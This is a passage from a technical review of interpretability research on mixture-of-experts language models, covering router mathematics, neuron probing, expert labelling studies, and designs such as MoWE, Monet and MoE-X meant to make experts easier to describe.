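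Much of the apparent disagreement about how interpretable mixture-of-experts models are disappears once we consider neurons, whole experts and the router's choice of experts separately, because some can be clearer than others. Some researchers find that neurons inside experts are easier to interpret than those in dense models, and that most experts can be described in one sentence. Others find that a typical expert handles about eleven separate topics, or doubt that routing follows any pattern a person would recognize.

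### One token's path through the layer

Suppose a token reaches an MoE layer with residual stream x, and the layer has N experts. The router is a grid of weights R with one row per expert, and the experts with the highest scores run:

s = Rx

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) for the chosen experts, and 0 for the rest

y = Σᵢ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

Here gᵢ is the weight on expert i, Eᵢ(x) is its output, and y is the update that the layer adds to the residual stream. (In some models the sum under the fraction covers all experts, in others only the chosen ones.) Each expert is a small feed-forward layer, usually of this form:

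h = Swish(W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x)

E(x) = W₃h

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The entries of h are the expert's neurons. Swish almost never gives exactly zero, so nearly every neuron in a chosen expert is active, and the sparsity comes entirely from the choice of experts.

Suppose a layer runs two of its four experts, whose scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The formula turns these scores into 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer runs the first two experts, multiplies their outputs by 0.64 and 0.24, and adds the results to the stream. In OLMoE, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, each layer has 64 experts of 1,024 neurons and runs eight, so 8,192 of the layer's 65,536 neurons process the token. The next layer has its own router, which selects experts separately.

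Without some correction, routers tend to send nearly everything to a few experts. Designers therefore often add a load-balancing penalty to the training loss. A common version is

penalty = α · N · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it, and α sets the strength. With four experts, N · Σ fᵢPᵢ is 1 if all are used equally and 4 if one expert gets everything. The penalty takes no account of what the tokens mean, but it may influence which topics end up together.

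### Less superposition in a toy model

Chaudhari and colleagues looked for superposition in networks like the one that stored five features in a pentagon, but with 100 features and several experts of a few dimensions each. An expert's weights for a feature form a vector whose length is close to 1 if the expert stores the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. Adding the squared lengths therefore roughly counts the features an expert stores, and the researchers average this count over the experts:

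features per dimension = (1/k) · Σₑ pₑ · ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

Here k is the number of experts that run, m is the number of dimensions in each expert, and pₑ is how often expert e is used. A result above 1 means superposition.

By this measure, superposition fell as the researchers divided a fixed total size among 4, 10 and then 20 experts. The experts became smaller and more numerous, but the share that ran hardly changed. The three networks ran one of 4, two of 10 and five of 20, or 25, 20 and 25 percent, so the result doesn't show that running a smaller share of the experts reduces superposition. The formula is also ambiguous, because the paper describes pₑ both as the probability that an expert is used, which adds up to k over all experts, and as its average weight, which adds up to 1. If the researchers used the average weight, dividing by k would by itself have lowered the figure for the networks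 that run more experts.

Another experiment varied the share of experts that were active, by running one expert out of one, two or three. The experts generally stored the feature of interest with less superposition when there were more of them. But every expert was the same size, so the sparser networks were also larger in total.

Dividing a network into experts most clearly changes which features can interfere with each other. In a dense network with six dimensions, any of the 10 features it stored could interfere with any other. When Chaudhari and colleagues divided the six dimensions among three experts, the network stored eight features, and only those in the same expert could interfere. Among 1,000 experts from 100 networks, 387 stored exactly one feature cleanly and 461 stored none cleanly. The router also learned to match inputs to the experts with one clean feature. When that feature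 was the only one present, the router picked its expert 67 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent over all inputs.

Less superposition does not guarantee readable neurons, though. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if it is at right angles to the other features, even if it is spread over several neurons. Whether single neurons become clearer has to be tested on real models.

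### Finding one neuron for a concept

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared six MoE language models with six dense ones. They chose 58 concepts that a program can label: 16 parts of speech, 20 concepts from computer code, 12 from LaTeX (a language for typesetting formulas), and 10 simple properties of text, such as consisting only of digits.

They measured how many neurons it takes to recognize each concept. For a given concept and expert, they found the k neurons whose average activation differs most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept from those k neurons alone, with k ranging from 1 to 64. If one neuron is enough, the concept has a neuron of its own. If the probe needs dozens, the concept is spread out. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the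 probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The MoE models did better. The gap was largest at k = 1, where experts often had nearly perfect scores and dense models scored poorly, and it narrowed as the probes used more neurons. For most comparisons, Herbst and colleagues paired models with similar numbers of active parameters, so the MoE model was much larger in total. They therefore also compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about the same total size. OLMoE still scored higher, even though OLMo-7B uses about seven times as many parameters on each token.

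Scores were also higher in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B runs a quarter of its experts and scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6 percent. If this trend continues, making models sparser to save computation will also make their neurons easier to interpret.

### Two ways the comparison could favour experts

The probes for an expert use only the tokens that the router sent to it. Leaving out other tokens is reasonable when describing that expert, because it never runs on them, but it also makes the probe's task easier than in a dense layer. Suppose a text has 1,000 nouns, the router sends 200 of them to one expert, and a neuron there detects 190. Recall is 95 percent by this method, but the neuron finds only 19 percent of all the nouns in the text. Understanding how the model handles nouns would also require finding the neurons in other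 experts that detect the other 800.

A probe may even score well only because of which tokens the router sends to the expert. If 90 percent of an expert's tokens are nouns, a probe that answers "noun" every time gets an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron. Herbst and colleagues begin with equal numbers of positive and negative tokens, but they don't mention balancing them again after removing the tokens that the router sent to other experts.

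The second possible bias comes from picking the best expert. For each concept, the researchers train a probe on every layer of a dense model and on every expert of an MoE model, and report the best result. An MoE model gets many more attempts:

| Model | Experts that run | Probes per concept and k | Neurons available to each probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, dense | – | 32 | 11,008 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 14,336 |
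| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 6,144 | 768 |

The highest score among many probes is partly due to luck, and luck matters more when each probe is tested on fewer tokens. Herbst and colleagues collect 5,000 tokens per concept and test on a quarter of them, so each probe in OLMo-7B has 1,250 test tokens, but an average expert in OLMoE receives only about 156. If every probe in both models had a true accuracy of 80 percent, the best of 32 in OLMo-7B would score about 82 percent and the best of 1,024 in OLMoE about 90 percent. Choosing the best probe on separate data would remove this advantage, but the researchers don't describe doing so.

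The trend with sparsity has the same problem, because the sparser models in the table also get more attempts, with fewer tokens each. The gap narrows at larger k, which is somewhat reassuring because extra attempts should help at every k. But scores that are already close to 1 leave little room for a gap. A fairer test would be to choose the expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, treating its neurons as zero wherever the router did not pick it.

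Even a fair test of this kind would cover only a few of OLMoE's roughly one million neurons, because the method selects the best neuron for each of 58 concepts, many of them as simple as capital letters. It can show that some neurons are clean, but not that most are.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, tried to compare features without choosing concepts in advance. They trained a dense model and an MoE model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters, on the same billion tokens. Using a crosscoder, an SAE with one dictionary for two models, they found 3,226 features specific to the dense model, 910 specific to the MoE and 18,940 shared. They interpret this as a sign that the MoE has fewer but more specialized features, though nobody has checked what the features mean. However, the MoE-specific features fired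 more often than the shared ones, which we would not expect of specialized features, and some of the shared features pointed in opposite directions in the two models.

### Labels for whole experts

If an expert's neurons are easy to interpret and the router sends it only certain tokens, the expert as a whole may have a single recognizable function. Interpreting experts instead of neurons would then be much quicker, because OLMoE has about a million neurons but only 1,024 experts. To test this, Herbst and colleagues had a language model label hundreds of experts.

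They measured how strongly an expert affects each token by the size of its weighted output, gᵢ · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖. For each expert, they collected the 40 short passages in which this number was highest. They gave the labelling model 20 of these passages, along with the words that the expert made more likely, and it wrote one sentence about the expert's role. Another run of the model then tried to distinguish 10 of the remaining passages from 10 that strongly activated other experts in the same layer. The F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts and often above 0.9 for those in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

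Some of the labels are very specific. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and another completes the jargon of role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B deals with the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts carry out narrow tasks, rather than covering broad subjects such as biology or reacting to particular tokens.

They tested the labels on new sentences written to trigger a particular expert. For the sentence "We need to address the elephant in the room", they checked whether the expert labelled for this kind of phrase helped to predict "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. Since OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, an expert has to do little more than be chosen to meet this standard. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out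 80 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for an expert chosen at random. The test therefore shows that labels help to predict when an expert runs, but it is weaker evidence of what the expert does.

The researchers also sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and compared the words each expert promotes with the average for its layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the LaTeX expert differed from the average by 0.05 with 10 groups and by 0.35 with 5,000. They take the higher scores with finer groups as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But dividing groups into smaller ones can never reduce this measure, so some of the increase would occur whatever the experts did. A more informative result is that the tokens this expert receives differ from the layer's average by only 0.07, even with 5,000 groups. A list of those tokens would therefore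 not reveal the expert's specialty, which lies in the words it promotes.

Some labels fail because they are too narrow. One expert in OLMoE was labelled "achievement and overcoming verbs" because some of its strongest examples contained words such as "defeat" and "prevail", but it also handled ordinary verbs such as "pull", "call" and "raise". Every passage that fitted the label belonged to the expert, but the label covered only one in ten of the expert's passages, so the F1 was 0.18. A broader label would have worked here, but no single short label would work for an expert with several unrelated functions.

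### Unrelated topics in one expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue for the superposed specialization hypothesis, that an expert normally handles several topics with little in common. They note that text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Under the alternative, which they call the domain specialization hypothesis, those topics would be related, and one expert might handle anatomy, diseases and surgery.

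They give two reasons to expect unrelated topics to share an expert. The first comes from superposition, where features interfere only when they are present together. Anatomy and surgery often come up in the same passage, while bruises and electronic components rarely do, so the second pair would interfere less in a shared expert.

The other reason is load balancing. If a training batch consists mostly of medical text, the load-balancing penalty pushes the router to spread that text over all the experts, including any that would otherwise specialize in law or cooking. This argument depends on batches being small and covering few subjects. It is weaker for OLMoE, whose batches have 4 million tokens and should cover a wide range of subjects. OpenAI has not published the batch size for gpt-oss-20b, the other model in the study.

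To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used SAEs to break each token's residual stream into features. They estimated how much each feature raises an expert's score above the cut-off for selection, and took the 20 most influential features for every expert. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If they were a random assortment, they would fall into about

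50 · (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters. The averages were 10.8 for a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 for a late layer of gpt-oss-20b.

These figures rule out the simplest form of domain specialization, but they don't show that experts are random assortments of features. The features in an expert have more in common than chance would produce, although the chance figure assumes clusters of equal size and would be lower for unequal ones. The number of clusters also depends on how finely the algorithm divides topics. Features for anatomy, diseases and surgery might occupy three clusters and still belong to one subject. An expert that handles verbs might have features about cooking, war and finance, which would look unrelated even though the expert processes them all in the same way. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens that need similar processing.

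One randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b shows how varied the features can be. It runs on words for injuries such as "bruised" and "blister", code and scientific notation, the last parts of brand names, and names of electronic components such as diodes and resistors. These have no obvious task in common.

### Scores of 0.49 and 0.60

Lasy and colleagues then used the features to write better descriptions. For each expert, they took the 45 most influential features and showed a language model two sets of passages per feature. The feature was active in both sets, but the router picked the expert only in the first. The model combined all of this into one description of the expert, which could list several unrelated cases. A second language model used the description to judge 100 new passages per expert, 15 of which contained tokens sent to that expert.

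| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels made by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The descriptions are clearly better than the alternatives, but far from complete. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, only 47 percent of the passages that seemed to fit a description had gone to the expert, and the descriptions missed 36 percent of the passages that had. Unreliable judging is probably not the main cause, since in a small check the language model agreed with human judges 86 percent of the time, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other.

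The score of 0.49 is not comparable with the figures above 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues report, because F1 depends on the proportion of test passages that belong to the expert. Suppose a label fits 80 percent of an expert's passages and 20 percent of other passages. In a test with 10 passages of each kind, its F1 is 0.80. In a test with 15 of the expert's passages and 85 others, its F1 falls to 0.55, because more of the other passages match falsely. Answering yes for every passage scores 0.67 in the first test and 0.26 in the second.

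The tests also use different passages. Herbst and colleagues test labels on passages where the expert has its largest effect, while Lasy and colleagues test on any passage in which the router chose the expert. A label that fits the strongest cases can be wrong about the rest. When Lasy and colleagues used the earlier method to label experts in OLMoE, 19 percent of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

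### Routing follows the hidden state

In the paper with the most pessimistic title, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that looking for the meaning of expert choices is the wrong approach. The router only multiplies a token's hidden state (its residual stream, rescaled) by a grid of weights. For two hidden states x₁ and x₂,

‖Rx₁ − Rx₂‖ ≤ ‖R‖ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

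so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores, and usually the same experts. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version of this limit and confirm the pattern in five models. They conclude that specialization comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, and that explaining it is at least as hard as explaining those.

They describe similar hidden states as both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but their measurements support only sufficiency. Tokens with very different hidden states sometimes use the same experts. This is unavoidable because the grid in OLMoE's router turns a hidden state of 2,048 numbers into 64 scores, which leaves at least 1,984 independent directions in which the hidden state can change without affecting any score.

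Lasy and colleagues see the router's linearity as an advantage for explaining its choices, because SAE features are also directions in the hidden state, and the router can respond only to information encoded as directions. In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, a probe that used all the active SAE features predicted the router's choices with an average F1 of 0.73. Keeping only the strongest feature on each token reduced this to 0.19. Routing is therefore fairly predictable from features, but it depends on many of them at once.

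Wang and colleagues took solutions by 60 reasoning models to 30 problems from a mathematics competition, ran the texts through three MoE models, and listed the experts that handled most of the tokens in each solution. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on either. Two lists of 20 experts with 15 in common, for example, have an overlap of 15/25, or 60 percent. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60 percent on average, which is the paper's best-known figure. Solutions to different problems by one model overlapped about as much, and two solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped much more.

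So the way a solution is written affects routing about as much as the problem it solves, which makes it hard to infer the topic of a single text from the experts that process it. Every text in the test was a solution to a mathematics problem, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of subject in general. When Wang and colleagues compared mathematical texts with general web pages, the hidden states differed more between the two sources than within either, which fits earlier reports that different subjects use different experts.

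Their results on prompts and answers cast more doubt on expert labels. In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read an exam question as to read a passage about the history of Wimbledon, and the experts it used differed only as it wrote an answer. Removing 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10 percent on prompts, but by much more once the text included an answer. A comparable model without a reasoning stage did not show this overlap, so it may be peculiar to certain models. But both sets of expert labels come from models reading existing text, and an expert could have a different role when a model writes its own.

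### Subjects that cross expert boundaries

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (November 2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by looking for neurons, instead of experts, that specialize in particular areas. They gave six models texts from areas such as mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. They measured a neuron's importance for an area by the total size of its contributions to the residual stream on that area's texts, each scaled by the router's weight on its expert. In each layer, they selected the most important 6.25 percent of neurons for each area.

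Two samples of text from the same area shared 58 to 74 percent of their important neurons, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples from different areas and about 6 percent for random sets. Some of this agreement occurs because the same experts run, since the measure includes the router's weight. But the real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than it would be if the number of neurons from each expert stayed the same and the neurons were chosen at random, so the agreement extends to particular neurons within experts.

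Neurons important only to one area are concentrated in a minority of experts. For a typical area, between 13 and 23 percent of experts had significantly more than their share of these neurons, and together they held 66 to 83 percent of them. The router also sent these experts more text from their own area than from others, by between 4 and 26 percentage points depending on the model. But the same experts also held neurons for other areas, so the router can favor certain experts for mathematical text even though none of them is dedicated to mathematics.

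Multiple-choice questions and ordinary text on the same subjects shared only about 35 percent of their important neurons, so some of the apparent specialization by subject may reflect format instead. Zhou and colleagues did not determine what the individual neurons represent, so identifying a consistent set of them is not yet an explanation.

Evidence also suggests that the router's choices can help researchers interpret a model even if those choices have no simple names. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained sparse dictionaries on the outputs of 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4, an open Google model. Small dictionaries, one for each expert, explained 51.8 percent of the variation in the outputs. Dictionaries with the same total number of entries, but organized by the rank of an expert's score instead of its identity, explained 48.1 percent. Shuffling which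 dictionary belonged to which expert reduced the figure to 38.7 percent. Part of the advantage may be geometric, since each expert can write to at most a quarter of the available dimensions. Nobody has tested whether people find the entries easier to understand.

### Where the findings conflict

The neurons in an expert can be easy to label even if the expert as a whole is not. For example, one neuron could respond to bruises and another to diodes. The theory even suggests that clear neurons and mixed experts go together. If features interfere only with others in the same expert, a router can reduce interference by sending topics that rarely occur together to the same expert. This makes the neurons clearer but the expert harder to describe. The low readability score that Mankash and colleagues found for a standard MoE is consistent with clear neurons, because the score is for the coordinates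 of the layer's output, where the contributions of several experts mix.

The findings conflict on whether a short label can describe an expert. Herbst and colleagues say that experts are coherent enough to describe in one sentence, while Lasy and colleagues say that most are not. Both studied OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, although OLMoE is the only model whose experts they both labelled, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. A better explanation is that an expert has one prominent function, which dominates its strongest effects, and many minor ones. Testing the same labels on passages where the expert has strong, moderate and weak effects would show whether this is true. Until then, the labels are best understood as descriptions of what experts do when they are most active.

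The evidence on whether experts specialize by subject may also conflict, though less sharply. Lasy and colleagues sorted text into 16 sources, such as scientific papers and code, and found that most experts in gpt-oss-20b received roughly the same mixture as the whole collection. Zhou and colleagues found clear preferences, but they studied other models, and the size of the preferences varied a good deal among them.

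The disagreement over labels affects how much work interpreters have left. If one sentence per expert were enough, 1,024 sentences would describe all the experts in OLMoE, and a few people could check them in a week. At 45 features per expert, interpreters would have to describe about 46,000 features, and RouterInterp's score of 0.60 shows that even these leave many of the router's choices unexplained. The evidence for clear meanings is strongest for single neurons, but interpreters would have to explain about a million of them.

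## Mixture-of-experts models designed to be interpretable

Ordinary MoE training does not reward experts for being easy to describe. Several groups have tried to make them easier to describe through the model's design, by restricting where experts write their outputs, how large they are, or how many of their neurons fire. Mankash and colleagues ran the closest comparison between such a design and a dense model at equal compute. Their design, Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE), made the outputs of the model's layers much easier to describe, but lost most of the accuracy that a standard MoE gains over a dense model.

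### One output coordinate per expert

In their standard MoE, each chosen expert produces a full list of 768 numbers, and the layer adds the 38 lists together to get its update for the residual stream. Any one number in the update, called a coordinate, can therefore contain contributions from all 38 experts. In MoWE, an expert still reads all 768 numbers of the stream, but it produces only one number and always writes it to the same coordinate. Each layer has 768 experts, one per coordinate, and the router picks 38 of them:

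yₑ = gₑ · uₑ(x) if the router picks expert e, and 0 otherwise

Here yₑ is coordinate e of the update, gₑ is the router's weight on the expert, and uₑ(x) is the expert's output. On every token, 38 coordinates receive a value and the other 730 are zero. Each expert's eight neurons read the stream and combine into the single output. An expert has 12,296 weights, compared with 18,432 in the standard MoE, because it has only eight outgoing weights instead of 6,144.

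The separation holds only within one layer's update. The next layer adds its update to the same 768 coordinates of the stream, and attention can write to all of them. Coordinate 402 may therefore have one meaning in layer 3's update and an unrelated one in layer 4's, while the stream contains the sum of the updates.

Mankash and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial data, to separate the effect of routing from the effect of writing. Each example came from one of 32 hidden causes, which determined which bits were likely to be on in the input and the target. The networks had to predict the target from the input. Dense, standard MoE and MoWE networks did this equally well, and in both kinds of MoE the choice of experts revealed most of the information needed to identify the cause. But the standard MoE's output mixed the causes more than MoWE's did. Each coordinate of MoWE's output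 responded to fewer causes, and switching off one expert's coordinates harmed predictions for fewer of them.

### How specific is a description?

For the main comparison, the researchers trained 19-layer language models on 10 billion tokens, half from scientific documents and half from code. They scored 100 coordinates in each layer. For each coordinate, they took the most active token from each of 1,024 texts and ranked the surrounding passages by activation. A language model described the coordinate from the top 20 passages and rated, from 0 to 10, how well the description fitted the next 20. Dividing the average rating by 10 gives a raw score r.

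A vague description can get a high r by fitting almost anything. The researchers therefore rated the same passages against a description borrowed from another coordinate in the same layer, which gives q, and calculated

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

If a coordinate's own description scores 0.6 and the borrowed one scores 0.2, specificity is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A description that scores no better than the borrowed one has a specificity of zero.

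| Model | Loss | Own description (r) | Borrowed description (q) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE | 2.22 | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| MoWE | 2.417 | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |

The coordinates' own descriptions fit about equally well in all three models, though best in the standard MoE. Most of the difference in score comes from the borrowed descriptions. In the standard MoE, 56 percent of the strongest passages were computer code, compared with 39 percent in MoWE, so a description such as "programming code" would fit many of its coordinates. The score therefore depends as much on how different the coordinates are from one another as on whether each has a clear meaning.

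The standard MoE scored lower than the dense model. This is probably not due to chance, since an earlier, smaller pair of models scored in the same order (0.193 for the MoE and 0.388 for the dense model). But neither the dense model's coordinates nor the standard MoE's seem to have any special meaning. When the researchers replaced the coordinates with random mixtures of all 768, the dense model's score stayed at 0.375 and the standard MoE's rose slightly, to 0.289. MoWE's fell from 0.523 to 0.384.

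We should expect this, because nothing in a dense layer or a standard MoE layer ties a concept to a particular output coordinate. If single units in those models have meanings, the neurons are the natural candidates. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons are clearer in ordinary MoE models than in dense ones. Mankash and colleagues did not score neurons.

MoWE's advantage may also come simply from the sparsity of its coordinates rather than from its separate experts. Each coordinate is zero on about 95 percent of tokens, while a dense model's coordinates are almost never exactly zero. A dense layer that kept only its 38 largest outputs might also be easier to interpret, but the researchers did not train one.

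### What equal compute leaves unequal

The dense model and MoWE perform almost the same number of multiplications per token (133.2 million and 133.4 million), but MoWE stores 274.2 million parameters and the dense model stores 103.5 million. The router, which has to score all 768 experts, performs more than half of the multiplications in a MoWE feed-forward layer.

Matching compute also gave the dense model unusually narrow feed-forward layers. Each has 455 neurons and 768 outputs, whereas such layers normally have several times as many neurons as outputs. All 768 output coordinates are therefore mixtures of the same 455 neurons, which may make it harder for the coordinates to differ from one another.

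In a 10-layer pilot, the researchers also trained a dense model with as many parameters as MoWE. It used twice as much compute per token but was trained on half as many tokens, so the total training compute was about the same. The dense model's loss was 2.83, compared with 2.96 for MoWE. The researchers did not report how readable the dense model was, so there is no equal-size comparison for the clarity result.

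In the main experiment, MoWE overtook the compute-matched dense model only after about 5.5 billion tokens. Its final lead of 0.035 is small but probably real, since the two runs of each design ended within 0.003 of each other. The evidence on clarity is weaker, because the researchers scored only one trained model of each design and used a language model as the judge. It is also uncertain how well the design scales. With 10 layers and 3 billion tokens, MoWE was 0.11 behind the dense model at a width of 768 and 0.32 behind at a width of 1,024, although the wider model was improving quickly when training stopped.

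Unlike the weight-sparse models, MoWE runs almost as fast as the dense model, at 97.7 percent of its speed in one test.

### Compared with a sparse autoencoder

Mankash and colleagues also trained SAEs on the dense model and on MoWE, using the same outputs they had already scored. The SAEs had 12,288 entries per layer, with 38 active at a time. Specificity rose from 0.375 for the dense model's own coordinates to 0.489 for its SAE entries, and from 0.523 to 0.556 for MoWE. MoWE's own coordinates are thus about as specific as the dense model's SAE entries, and they are part of the model itself rather than of an approximation of it.

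The SAE still offers a more detailed description. On average, 52 percent of the dense model's SAE entries never became active, which leaves about 5,800 working entries per layer, compared with 768 coordinates in MoWE. The scores cover only working entries. The SAEs left 6.2 percent of the variation unexplained in the dense model's outputs and 0.3 percent in MoWE's. A low error is easier to achieve for MoWE because its updates have only 38 nonzero values, which an SAE with 38 active entries can copy.

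### Tracing the word "degrees"

If a model's own coordinates have labels, researchers can try to trace a prediction through them directly. Mankash and colleagues labelled nearly all of the MoWE model's 14,592 coordinates, then examined how it completes "A right angle is 90". The model assigns "degrees" a probability of 71.5 percent. The researchers switched off each of the 722 coordinates active on the last token, one at a time, and recorded the effect on later coordinates and on the score for "degrees".

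They used these effects to select a path of four coordinates. The first, in layer 3, responds to written numbers and supports one in layer 7 for numbers in measurements. The layer 7 coordinate supports one in layer 8 for quantities, which supports one in layer 13 for measurements and distances. Each link was stronger than at least 95 percent of the alternatives from the same layer. The coordinates were also active on prompts about other angles, but weak or inactive on prompts about the number of sides of a shape.

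Switching off all four lowered the pre-softmax score for "degrees" by 1.79, while switching off a random group of four lowered it by less than 0.15 in 95 percent of cases. The probability of "degrees" fell only to 67.0 percent. It would have fallen to about 30 percent if the other words had kept their scores, so the scores of competing words must have dropped by nearly as much. The path supports "degrees", but most of its effect is not specific to that word.

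The researchers then took the seven largest positive values from this prompt, multiplied them by 1.5, and added them while the model read "A rectangle has four". The most likely next word changed from "sides" to "degrees". None of 500 random sets of coordinates produced this change. The researchers chose the prompts and the multiplier after looking at results, so this is more an illustration than a test.

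In another experiment, which used separate test data, a detector that reads 15 coordinates flagged 99 of 100 requests about building explosives and 8 of 100 harmless ones. For each flagged request, the researchers added fixed values, taken from a half-written refusal, to seven of the model's coordinates. The model's next word after "I am" became "not" for all 99 dangerous requests, but the researchers did not check how the sentence would continue. The same method changed no predictions in the dense model. However, a dense model spreads its activity over all its coordinates, so changing only seven is a poor way to steer it.

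### Hundreds of thousands of tiny experts

Other designs try to give each expert a single meaning by making experts very small. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built models with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing them all separately would take far too much memory, so Monet assembles each expert from two halves, with 512 choices for each half:

512 × 512 = 262,144

In one version, the first half contains the incoming weights and the second half the outgoing ones. The number of parameters then grows only with the square root of the number of experts. But experts that share a half are not independent. If the router picks first halves 3 and 5 and second halves 7 and 9, all four combinations run, even if some are not useful. The implementation also computes every half and multiplies the unwanted ones by zero, so Monet does not save computation the way an ordinary MoE does.

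Some of the experts look very specific. One responds to U.S. states and another to chemical compounds. One responds to "Bay" in names such as "Bay Area", while another responds to the same letters in "Bayesian". These are selected examples, and Park and colleagues say they have not measured how interpretable the experts are in general.

Their numerical evidence is about groups of experts. In a model trained on code, they removed the experts that the router favoured for Python. The share of Python problems that the model could solve within 100 attempts fell by 30.6 percentage points, while the average for five other programming languages fell by 1.1 points. This shows that knowledge of Python is well separated from knowledge of other languages, but not that any single expert has one meaning.

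Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, made each expert as small as possible. A rank-1 expert reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction:

E(x) = b · SiLU(a · x)

where a and b are lists of weights and SiLU is another name for Swish. The router turns each token into a list of 64 numbers and picks the experts whose own lists point in the most similar direction. Researchers can therefore compare experts by their positions without running the model on any text.

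Ternovtsii and Bilak's results do not support their description of rank-1 experts as monosemantic by construction. They inspected the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts in a small model promotes most. About 15 percent of the experts had a clear single topic, such as European capitals or words for time. Another 8 percent turned one kind of input into another kind of output, 12 percent handled very common tokens and fragments, and 65 percent were moderately polysemantic. The low share of single-topic experts isn't surprising, because a rank-1 expert is a neuron that a router can skip. Like an ordinary neuron, it reads one direction and writes one direction.

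The interpretable experts affect the model's predictions. Moving the router's position towards an expert for time words made such words more likely on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321 percent. Blocking an expert for place names made place names 23 percent less likely, but blocking one for numbers had no effect because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts. Steering was about as strong with a standard router, so the main advantage of similarity routing is that the experts are easier to find.

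Even if every expert had a clear label, some meanings could remain hidden in combinations of experts. A commenter on the forum post *Interpretable by Construction*, a status report on a project that builds on Monet, gives an example in which one expert alone means "dog", another alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". Training to predict text encourages such combinations because they let a model store more concepts in the same number of experts. The project allows up to 12 experts per layer on each token, so many such combinations are possible, and the post says that single-meaning experts remain a goal that the project has not demonstrated.

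### Fewer active neurons inside each expert

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoE-X, which has a few large experts with only a small share of their neurons active at a time. It uses ReLU inside the experts instead of a smooth function that is almost never exactly zero. In a test with two experts running, this change reduced the average number of active neurons from 4,091 to 166.

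The router also favours experts in which few neurons are likely to fire. Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of an MoE, so the router estimates the number from the averages and spreads of the expert's weights:

expected active neurons = D · Φ(μ/σ)

Here D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and σ are the estimated mean and spread of their values before ReLU, and Φ(μ/σ) is the chance that a value drawn from a bell curve with that mean and spread is positive. If μ/σ is −1, for example, this chance is about 16 percent, so about 325 of an expert's 2,048 neurons should be active.

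To measure clarity, Yang and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, where the true state of the board is always known. Coverage takes each property of the board, finds the neuron that detects it best, and averages the F1 scores. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board. All the models below have the same number of active parameters and nearly equal losses:

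| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet (two versions) | 0.283–0.312 | 0.482–0.528 |
| Standard MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet scored below the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because its experts share halves with one another, but the test comes from the designers of a competing model. The standard MoE scored above the dense model on this test, the opposite of what Mankash and colleagues found. The results probably differ because this test scores neurons rather than output coordinates.

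Part of the advantage probably comes from size. The standard MoE and MoE-X each have 16,384 neurons in the layer, while the dense model has 4,096. Coverage is based on the best neuron, so the larger models have four times as many candidates. In a preliminary test, a dense model with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table, although the two tests may not be directly comparable. MoE-X improves on the standard MoE almost entirely in reconstruction, and nearly all of that gain comes from ReLU. Reconstruction was 0.829 with ReLU alone, and the special router added only 0.011.

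### What the restrictions cost

The experiments measure performance in different ways, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful:

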